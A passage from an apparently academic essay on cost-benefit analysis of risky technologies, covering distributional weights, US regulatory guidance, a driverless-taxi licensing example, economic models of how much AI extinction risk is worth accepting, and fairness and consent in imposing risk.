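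Agencies avoid some of this bias by using one value of a statistical life for everybody. This helps poor people when someone else pays for their safety, but not when they pay for it themselves. A rule that adds $142 to the price of a car to cut the risk of death by one in 100,000 may force them to buy protection they would rather do without.

The method also does not require anyone to compensate the losers. It rests on the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a technology passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If they did, total well-being would rise because nobody would be worse off, but without compensation it may fall. Suppose driverless taxis save 1,000 commuters with incomes of $200,000 a total of $1 million a year, and cost 1,000 taxi drivers with incomes of $25,000 a total of $600,000. The taxis pass the test because the gains exceed the losses by $400,000,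 even if the losses hurt the drivers far more than the gains help the commuters.

Distributional weights try to correct this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by

$$w=\left(\frac{\text{reference income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\eta}.$$

With a reference income of $50,000 and η = 1, a dollar counts as 25 cents for the commuters and as two dollars for the drivers. The commuters' gain is then worth $250,000 and the drivers' loss $1.2 million, so the taxis produce a weighted net loss of $950,000. Weights like these bring the calculation closer to utilitarianism, though steeper ones would bring it closer to prioritarianism.

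Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use distributional weights, and that doing so would correct a bias against people on low incomes. Wolff is more doubtful, arguing that if every routine project had to pass a weighted test, governments would reject many that would leave even the poor better off over time.

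Economists often reply that redistribution belongs in the tax system. In the United States, however, tax rules now also have to go through cost-benefit analysis, which counts a transfer as zero because one party's gain cancels another's loss. An agency therefore cannot leave fairness to the tax system, because tax rules have to pass a test that ignores it. In *Reforming regulation*, Leiserson describes 2024 Treasury measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which officials expected to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the next administration moved to reverse part of the package, it counted $163 million in lower compliance costs and no other material economic effect.

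### The American rules in late 2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets out how agencies should do these calculations in Circular A-4. The version in force is the original from 2003. OMB published a revision in November 2023. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* reports that the revision lowered the discount rate to 2 percent and gave agencies guidance on analysing who gains and who loses. President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie, reports that OMB rescinded it the next month and reinstated the 2003 text.

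Agencies therefore again show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, and may also use a lower rate for effects on later generations. The economist Kenkel had objected to the 2023 draft because it departed from standard analysis, which measures efficiency alone. Guidance is still not entirely consistent across government. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* notes that, when it was written, OMB had not withdrawn the similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending.

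Two agencies changed how they value lives in early 2026. One was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in January stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, starting with a rule on gas turbines. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency's reason was that the old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The EPA said it would look for other techniques and still estimate emissions reductions.

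Caroline Cecot, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that leaving out large benefits while counting costs is not neutral, and that costs are uncertain too. She is right, because uncertainty is a reason to report a range, and no serious range for the value of avoiding a death includes zero. Leaving out benefits can also change the outcome. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimate that the health benefits lost through the EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants are worth more than twice the savings the agency expects.

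In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at $26 million each, twice the adult figure, for testing how sensitive its results were. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the higher value rested on four survey studies, none of them about product safety, and that the value of a person's life would halve on their eighteenth birthday. Federal agencies have also avoided lower values for old people since 2003, when the EPA's "senior discount" for people over 65 caused a public outcry.

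### Self-driving cars, now or later

Suppose a city can license driverless taxis now or in five years. The figures are invented, except for the value of a life. On the trips the taxis would take over, human drivers kill 100 people a year. Today's taxis would kill 50 a year if their software is sound, and the taxis available in five years will kill 20. But there is a 20 percent chance that today's software has a hidden fault. In that case the taxis will kill 200 people in the first year, the city will withdraw them, and the public will refuse to accept them again for the rest of the decade.

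| | Deaths, years 1–5 | Deaths, years 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait five years | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| License now, software sound | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| License now, software faulty | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

Compared with waiting, licensing now saves 250 lives if the software is sound and loses 500 if it is faulty. The expected value is 0.8 × 250 − 0.2 × 500 = 100 lives saved, or $1.42 billion at $14.2 million per life. If early licensing also requires $1 billion of work on the roads today, its net benefit is $420 million.

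If there is a fault, only 100 of the 500 extra deaths happen in the first year. The other 400 happen in years 6 to 10, when people are still driving themselves because they no longer trust a technology that has become much safer. The result of the calculation therefore depends as much on the public's reaction as on the engineering.

| Input changed | Expected lives saved by licensing now | Net benefit |
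|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | +$0.42 billion |
| Chance of a fault is 40 percent | −50 | −$1.71 billion |
| Today's taxis, if sound, kill 90 a year | −60 | −$1.85 billion |
| Value of a statistical life is $7 million | 100 | −$0.30 billion |
| Public accepts the safer taxis even after a fault | 180 | +$1.56 billion |
| Taxis improve only through use, so those licensed in five years still kill 50 a year | 250 | +$2.55 billion |
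| Discount rate is 7 percent | 99 (discounted) | +$0.40 billion |

The answer reverses if the chance of a fault exceeds about 24 percent, or if each life is valued at $7 million, roughly the American median that the Consumer Product Safety Commission cites. The discount rate hardly matters, because all the effects fall within ten years and discounting shrinks both the earlier gains and the later losses.

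In 2017, when almost no driverless cars were carrying passengers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied the same choice in *The Enemy of Good*. In hundreds of simulated futures, they compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands. In the taxi example, by contrast, licensing cars that are 10 percent safer leads to more expected deaths, but only because of the possible fault and the long withdrawal after it. Without that risk, licensing them would save 50 lives.

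Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). If deaths fell by the same percentage, the taxis in the example would kill 18 people a year at first instead of 50, and licensing them now would be better unless the chance of a fault was above about 37 percent.

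Whether it applies to deaths is harder to show. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to kill only about three people over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. An average over many miles can also hide a fault that appears only in unusual places, such as the freeway construction zone that led to California's ban. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. Splitting the decision this way was sensible, because the record on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars handle construction zones at freeway speed. The pause allows time to find out what went wrong, but it gives up any lives the cars would have saved on freeways in the meantime.

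### Whether to calculate at all

Wolff's best evidence against quantification comes from gambling policy. Over about fifteen years, researchers estimated the annual cost of one problem gambler at between £373 and £35,300, and all of them defended their methods aggressively. Wolff suspects that people mostly use such figures to support policies they already favour. A driverless taxi company and a taxi drivers' union could do the same, each choosing a believable probability of a fault that gives the answer it wants.

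In *What Do We Mean When We Talk about Weighing the Costs*, Kaebnick (2016) finds a counterargument to each of the usual arguments for cost-benefit analysis. Supporters call it objective because it uses the public's own values, but people with more money have more influence on those values. They call it transparent because anyone can check the arithmetic, but in practice only experts do. It has clear steps, but analysts often lack the information to carry them out. Kaebnick also describes less formal versions, in which officials describe effects in words and check only that costs are not wholly out of proportion to benefits. These versions suit a new technology with little data, but they leave more to the officials' judgement.

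Shrader-Frechette replies that the critics have found flaws in the method without showing that another is better. If people really cannot tell costs from benefits, as some critics maintain, no other way of making policy will work either. Officials who refuse to put a value on life still have to decide which safety measures to pay for, and appealing to wisdom does not settle whose wisdom should count. Wolff similarly argues for accountability, since other people can examine and attack a calculation but cannot check an official's intuition. In the EPA dispute, for example, Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis that corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors and turned its projected net benefit into a loss of $670 billion. Shrader-Frechette would also have groups with different values produce rival analyses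 of the same project, as Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have done.

Wolff concludes that maximising is a good procedure under four conditions. Similar decisions must come up regularly, people must be able to recover from any single loss, the same groups must not keep losing, and the gains and losses must be comparable. Over many such decisions, nearly everyone gains overall, so even someone who cares most about the worst off can accept the method. A technology that might cause human extinction fails the first two conditions. Driverless taxis come closer to meeting them because cities make transport decisions all the time and each passenger's risk is tiny, though Wolff admits it is hard to say exactly how small a risk of death has to be.

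The taxi drivers are a problem for the third condition, because people on low incomes often lose from one change after another. Wolff's answer is to add a second policy that keeps people who are already badly off from ending up worse off. Bentham had the same idea when he recommended bringing the printing press to Tripoli and Greece. He advised against putting the scribes out of work unless someone found them equally good jobs.

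## Calculations that weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction

Building an AI that might kill everyone does not meet Wolff's conditions for maximising, but economists and philosophers have still weighed the expected benefits against the risk. The highest risk of extinction they find worth taking ranges from about 2 percent to 97 percent. They differ mainly in how they value extra wealth and extra years of life, and in whether they count people who do not exist yet.

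### Faster growth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth from its usual 2 percent a year to 10 percent but might cause human extinction. In his first version, society decides how many years to run the AI. Each year of use permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1 percent figure for illustration.

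To compare the AI's benefit with its risk, he needs a value for a year of life. The usual American estimates imply about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10 percent to consumption, so it is worth running at first. But as people get richer, they will give up more to stay alive, and society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

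How soon that happens depends on η, the curvature parameter. With η = 1, utility is logarithmic, and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich as they are now, which takes 40 years. The total chance of extinction over that time is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With η = 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer than now. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. With η = 3, the total risk is about 2 percent.

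The 33 percent is also sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, running the AI costs 12 percent of consumption from the first day, and society should never switch it on, whatever the curvature of the utility function.

In the second version, all the danger comes at the start. Either the AI kills everyone immediately or it is safe for good. Society should use it if the value of the future with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving, exceeds the value of the future without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

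$$p^*=1-\frac{\text{value of the future without AI}}{\text{value of the future with AI}}.$$

| Curvature η | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row shows why curvature matters. When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling. If everyone lived at that ceiling from now on, the future would be worth 350 units in Jones's model at η = 2. With ordinary growth it is worth 325, because people get close to the ceiling anyway. Growth of 10 percent raises it to about 342, so the largest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9 percent. Even infinite wealth tomorrow would add only the 25 units between ordinary growth and the ceiling. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any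 risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

Halving mortality raises the ceiling on the future's value. If the yearly chance of dying falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the future is worth about 458 units. The acceptable risk is then 29 percent. Faster growth adds little to this figure. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the acceptable risk would still be about 26 percent.

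In the slides for the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) rounds these findings to 33 percent for logarithmic utility, 2 percent or less for stronger curvature, and 25 percent if AI halves mortality. Two percent is too low for η = 2, where the paper's two versions give 4 and 4.9 percent.

The third figure depends on the assumption that mortality will never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same halving thirty years later, the acceptable risk at η = 2 falls from 29 percent to about 15 percent. It would fall further if people could wait a few years for a safer AI that did the same work. Jones accepts that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk, and says that his simple models are not meant to settle whether to shut AI down.

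His results also imply that people should disagree about how much risk to accept for faster growth, since a person on a low income has reason to accept more than a person who already lives well.

### Spending to reduce the risk

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost about 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, but their response suggests that people will pay a lot to avoid a small chance of death.

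Suppose a person spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest of her income, *c*. Spending more lowers the risk of extinction, *p*(*x*), and if she survives, her remaining life is worth *V*. She wants to maximise

$$u(c)+\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)V.$$

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good spent on safety as it would if she consumed it, so *u*′(*c*) = −*p*′(*x*)*V*. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* gives Jones's condition:

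$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\varepsilon\times p\times\frac{V}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. The first term on the right, ε, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk, and the third is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

For a first estimate, Jones assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its size, and that the risk is 1 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives

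0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The full model replaces the guess for ε with a description of how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk of extinction ten years from now is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal amount is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

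Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks between zero and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs.

He derives a simple test for those cases. Spending is not worthwhile if

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1,

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and willingness to pay is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens. In the baseline this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6, and if the initial risk were 0.1 percent, it would be 0.3. People should spend nothing in any of these cases.

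However, the baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years would cost an average American about $88,000 of consumption. It would lower her risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The discrepancy in the March 2025 draft comes from the units. The model treats the ten years as a single period, so spending is a share of ten years' income, but it compares the value of life with one year's consumption. The willingness to pay of 0.6 is 60 percent of one year's GDP, or 6 percent of the decade's. With 0.06 in Jones's test, the product is 0.3, and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The average of 8.1 percent depends on the same units. The first estimate of 1.8 percent is right for a single year of spending, but it falls to about 0.18 percent a year if the spending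 has to last ten years.

With consistent units and Jones's other baseline inputs, spending to reduce the risk becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the optimal amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion that society should spend heavily may still be right, but only if the risk is higher than his baseline or reducing it is cheaper than he assumes. The second is quite possible. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, and the first few billion dollars of safety research could easily lower it by more per dollar.

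### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much bolder conclusion. He asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and expects that a safe one could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts the interests of existing people and ignores those of anyone who might be born later. He argues that for existing people, building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a fatal condition, because they will all die without it.

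His simplest calculation needs two numbers. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

$$(1-p)\times 1{,}400>40,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p<1-\frac{40}{1{,}400}\approx 97\%.$$

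This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. The break-even risk also falls quickly if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33, so the break-even risk is 44 percent.

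A launch that beats never launching may still be worse than launching later. Suppose safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate *r*. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 percent of the people now alive die before it happens. Bostrom's formula balances these, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r},$$

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the initial risk is *p*₀, reaching that point takes ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/*r* years. If the risk is already below *p*\*, waiting is a mistake.

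If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, the launch should wait about nine years, until the risk is 32 percent. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
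| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate, because waiting reduces the risk little if research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. The risk at launch is high in the slower cases because existing people lose so much by waiting. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate first, the nine-year wait would lengthen to 19 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 percent to 18 percent.

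In Bostrom's later models, the rate of progress can change. He expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself. In many of these models the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

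This is sensible if a pause at that stage is feasible. But the pause has to come when the technology is most valuable and developers are competing hardest, and Bostrom himself estimates that the leading companies are only a few months apart. If nobody can pause then, hurrying through the earlier stages sacrifices safety research for no benefit.

### Killing 97 percent of people

The break-even calculation also applies if only some people would die. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could equally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. The calculation would therefore justify killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years.

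If a fair lottery chose the survivors, everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Measured by life expectancy, the lottery would be better for everyone, and therefore better overall by the ex ante Pareto principle. Yet most people would call it an atrocity. A 97 percent chance of extinction seems even worse, because the lottery at least leaves survivors who can have children.

One reply is that killing people is different from allowing a dangerous technology. Many moral theories include that distinction, but a utilitarian who judges options by their outcomes cannot rely on it. Another reply is that the lottery leaves a few people enormously better off than the rest, while extinction affects everyone equally, so someone who cares about equality could reject the first and accept the second. But inequality is surely not the main thing wrong with killing nearly eight billion people.

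A better response is to question whether 1,400 years are 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them now. He therefore adds diminishing returns to extra years of life, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. This change alone lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to 93 percent, so mild risk aversion does not remove the problem. The most effective way to remove it is to count something besides the life-years of people now alive.

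In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for a calculation that counts only the well-being of the living, which gives no weight to the concern that Häggström and many other people have for future generations. He also thinks most ordinary people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. He considers it paternalistic to override them because they supposedly misunderstand their own interests, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions their consent.

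Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown advice that his readers may still follow. This is a little harsh, since the paper's subtitle mentions existing people and Bostrom says he is leaving the interests of future generations for later work. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes. Still, "swift to harbor" sounds like advice, and a policymaker could easily remember the slogan without the conditions.

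The criticism about preferences is stronger. If most people would refuse Bostrom's gamble even when they understood it, life expectancy is the wrong measure of the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, and a high life expectancy does not show that the gamble is good for them.

### Counting future generations

Counting future people changes the best launch date far more than any of Bostrom's adjustments. In the earlier case, the initial risk from AI is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its size each year. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, the only reason not to wait is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause in the meantime. Individual deaths do not count, as long as others replace the people who die. If the chance of dying out from another cause is 0.1 percent a year, the best launch date moves from nine years to about 64, when the risk from AI has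 fallen to 2 percent. By then, about 80 percent of the people now alive would be dead.

A total utilitarian would also count what each generation gains from an earlier launch, so the best delay could be shorter. But the main conflict remains between existing people, who have a strong interest in a launch during their lifetimes, and everyone who comes later, who has a strong interest in a safe one.

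Giving future generations more weight can justify either more or less caution about AI. Jones lowers the discount rate in his model to do this. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the acceptable risk of extinction at η = 2 falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives too and the population grows faster, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed.

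He gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so a total utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 percent. But this assumes the choice is now or never. If humanity could get the same longer lives a century later at almost no risk, only a few generations would miss the extra years by waiting. If the future is long, that loss is far smaller than the loss of all later generations to extinction.

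In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley worry that arguments from future generations justify too much sacrifice. If preventing extinction protects a future population a thousand times the size of today's, governments that gave all those people full weight should make extreme sacrifices for even tiny reductions in risk. They might, for example, have to cut pensions and medical care to build self-sustaining underground colonies. Voters would not support this, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on these arguments.

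They offer an ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. It covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures, including better vaccines and research on AI safety, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

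Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Transportation Department used in 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their $517 billion share is enough to justify the cost.

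Most of these inputs are cautious. If the package lowered the risk by 0.5 points, with a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits would be over 20 times the costs. The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which is a plausible judgment rather than a measurement. If the true figure were below about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans would no longer cover the $400 billion cost under their cautious assumptions.

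That figure also explains much of the difference from Jones. The package would cost a little over 1 percent of one year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, so Shulman and Thornley assume that the same spending lowers risk roughly twenty times as much. Part of the gap arises because they cover three dangers instead of one. The rest comes from a disagreement about how much the money can achieve, and neither paper has much evidence on that.

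Giving future people limited weight need not lead to extreme sacrifices. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, his baseline optimum rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Those percentages have the same problem with units, but the direction of the change is right. Shulman and Thornley would let present people decide how much they are willing to pay for the sake of later ones, for instance by funding refuges that could help civilisation recover. They expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight.

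In Jones's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on safety. Faster growth could then be safer in the long run, because it gets people through the dangerous period sooner.

Suppose that the danger ends once people are four times as rich, which takes about 70 years at 2 percent growth. An annual risk of 0.2 percent adds up to 13 percent over those 70 years. At 4 percent growth, the danger lasts only 35 years, and the total risk is 10 percent even if the annual risk rises to 0.3 percent. If the annual risk rises to 0.5 percent, the total is 16 percent, so faster growth is more dangerous.

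The argument works best for dangers that build up year by year, such as the risk of nuclear war. It is weaker for a danger that comes with a single step, such as launching a superintelligence, because taking the step earlier does not shorten the danger and might leave less time for safety research. Growth would help in that case only if it made people richer and more careful before they took the step.

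Extinction risk can also change how much people care about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Paradox of Doom* that people discount later benefits partly because they may not live to enjoy them. Someone who cares about her descendants has less reason to do so, because her children can enjoy the benefits if she dies, though not if humanity dies out. In a population of constant size, a family that values all its generations equally would therefore ignore individual deaths and discount the future only by the yearly risk of extinction.

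Such a family would give a benefit fifty years away 95 percent of its full weight if the risk were 0.1 percent a year, but only 36 percent if the risk were 2 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction will become more impatient and less willing to invest in long-term projects, including those to prevent extinction. As an exception, they allow that people may still pay for a measure they are convinced will lower the risk.

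The exception covers most of the cases that matter, since nobody should fund a safety measure without expecting it to work. Even so, the higher a lasting risk is, the less humanity gains by removing part of it. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and halving the risk adds another 100. If the risk is 2 percent a year, humanity can expect about 50 more years, and halving it adds another 50.

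If the danger is temporary, however, a greater risk makes prevention more valuable. If humanity faces one dangerous decade and is safe afterwards, halving a 20 percent risk saves ten times as much of the future as halving a 2 percent risk. Whether a greater danger from AI makes prevention more or less valuable therefore depends on how long the danger will last.

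## Risks imposed without consent, fairness and who decides

Bostrom's break-even risk is an average over everyone alive. Like any sum or average, it leaves out who chose the risk, who was exposed to it and whether they agreed. If a trial of a new technology kills ten people, the loss of well-being may be the same whether they volunteered or merely lived nearby. Many philosophers think consent matters in itself, while utilitarians usually reply that it matters only through its effects on well-being.

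### A coin toss for a kidney

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi concerns a good that only one person can have. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate it with a single donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. If each has a utility of 10 with the kidney and 2 without, the total is 12 whoever gets the kidney. By Harsanyi's theorem, giving it to Ann outright is therefore as good as tossing a coin. Most people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob what Diamond called a "fair shake".

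Harsanyi replied in 1975 that genes and the accidents of life already work as a lottery, because they determine who falls ill and who lives where. He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer than this "great biological lottery". Few people would think that reassigning everyone's genes at random would improve matters.

In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) answer that one draw is enough, so a second draw after nature's adds nothing. They replace Harsanyi's sum with formulas that favour the toss. One simple formula multiplies the two patients' expected utilities. The product is 10 × 2 = 20 if Ann is given the kidney outright, and 6 × 6 = 36 if a toss decides.

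But if Ann wins the toss, the hospital again faces a choice between scores of 20 and 36, so it seems to have a reason to keep tossing forever. Epstein and Segal's solution is to keep counting the chance Bob has already had. Planning a second toss if Ann wins the first would give her only a one-in-four chance overall. Her expected utility would be 4 and Bob's 8, for a score of 32, which is less than 36, so the hospital should stop after one toss.

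This defence works, but the product gives fairness a very large weight. It would favour a toss even if holding one reduced both patients' expected utility by about a quarter. Epstein and Segal's family of formulas includes some that give fairness less weight, but their axioms don't determine how much it should get. Harsanyi's reply is also weak for many technological risks, because the "lottery" that decides who lives beside a chemical plant gives poor people worse odds.

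In reply, John Broome keeps the sum but describes the outcomes differently. Going without a kidney after a fair draw is one outcome, and going without because nobody gave you a chance is a worse one. If the unfairness makes Bob one unit worse off, giving the kidney to Ann outright totals 11, so a utilitarian should toss the coin. This requires Bob to be worse off even if he never learns how the hospital decided, which a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain cannot accept. Broome's description also makes the theorem harder to apply, because expected-utility theory normally ranks every outcome at every probability, including certainty, and "Ann is certain to win a fair draw" is a contradiction. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but doubt that this alone is a full answer.

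Eyal disagrees with Diamond in *Against Fair Chances*, denying that fairness applies to the distribution of risks at all and seeing no intrinsic worth in equalising people's prospects. But there are also ordinary utilitarian reasons for drawing lots, which don't depend on Diamond's intuition. Epstein and Segal quote the judge in the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else guards against "partiality and oppression". A city choosing which district will host the first trial of a risky technology has the same reason to draw lots.

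In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2021) compares lotteries with the risks societies take and argues that the people who lose are owed a reason.

### Consent and limits on exposure

Rights theorists hold that each person has a claim against being killed or injured, and that other people's gains cannot simply outweigh it. On this view, a developer who puts people in danger needs their consent, or must at least keep the danger to each of them below some limit.

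Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid nearly everything. Even driving a friend to the airport slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way. If a technology exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, it will kill ten of them on average and will almost certainly kill at least one. Under a strict consent rule, any of the ten million could veto it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes a weaker condition. He holds that a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept traffic because they also ride in cars and receive deliveries. For a crew working behind a freeway closure like the one Waymo's cars entered, the risk from driverless cars meets Hansson's condition if the cars reduce the crew's risk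 on the way home by more than they increase it at the work site. It does not meet the condition if the crew's overall risk rises and they get nothing in return, even if total road deaths fall.

Contractualists look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, but they disagree about whether to judge a rule by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them afterwards. Most people will cycle to the shop to save half an hour, although walking is a little safer, so a rule that lets everyone run small risks for small benefits seems acceptable to all beforehand. Afterwards, a few people have died so that many others could save time, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify the rule to those who died. Judging by prospects is close to the ex ante Pareto principle, so a contractualist who does so has already accepted one of Harsanyi's main premises.

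### The two skiers

A numerical limit on risk looks like a compromise between forbidding all risk and adding up expected harms and benefits. For example, a rule might permit an action only if its chance of wrongly killing someone is below 10 percent. The choice of 10 percent rather than 9 or 11 may seem arbitrary, but Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a deeper problem.

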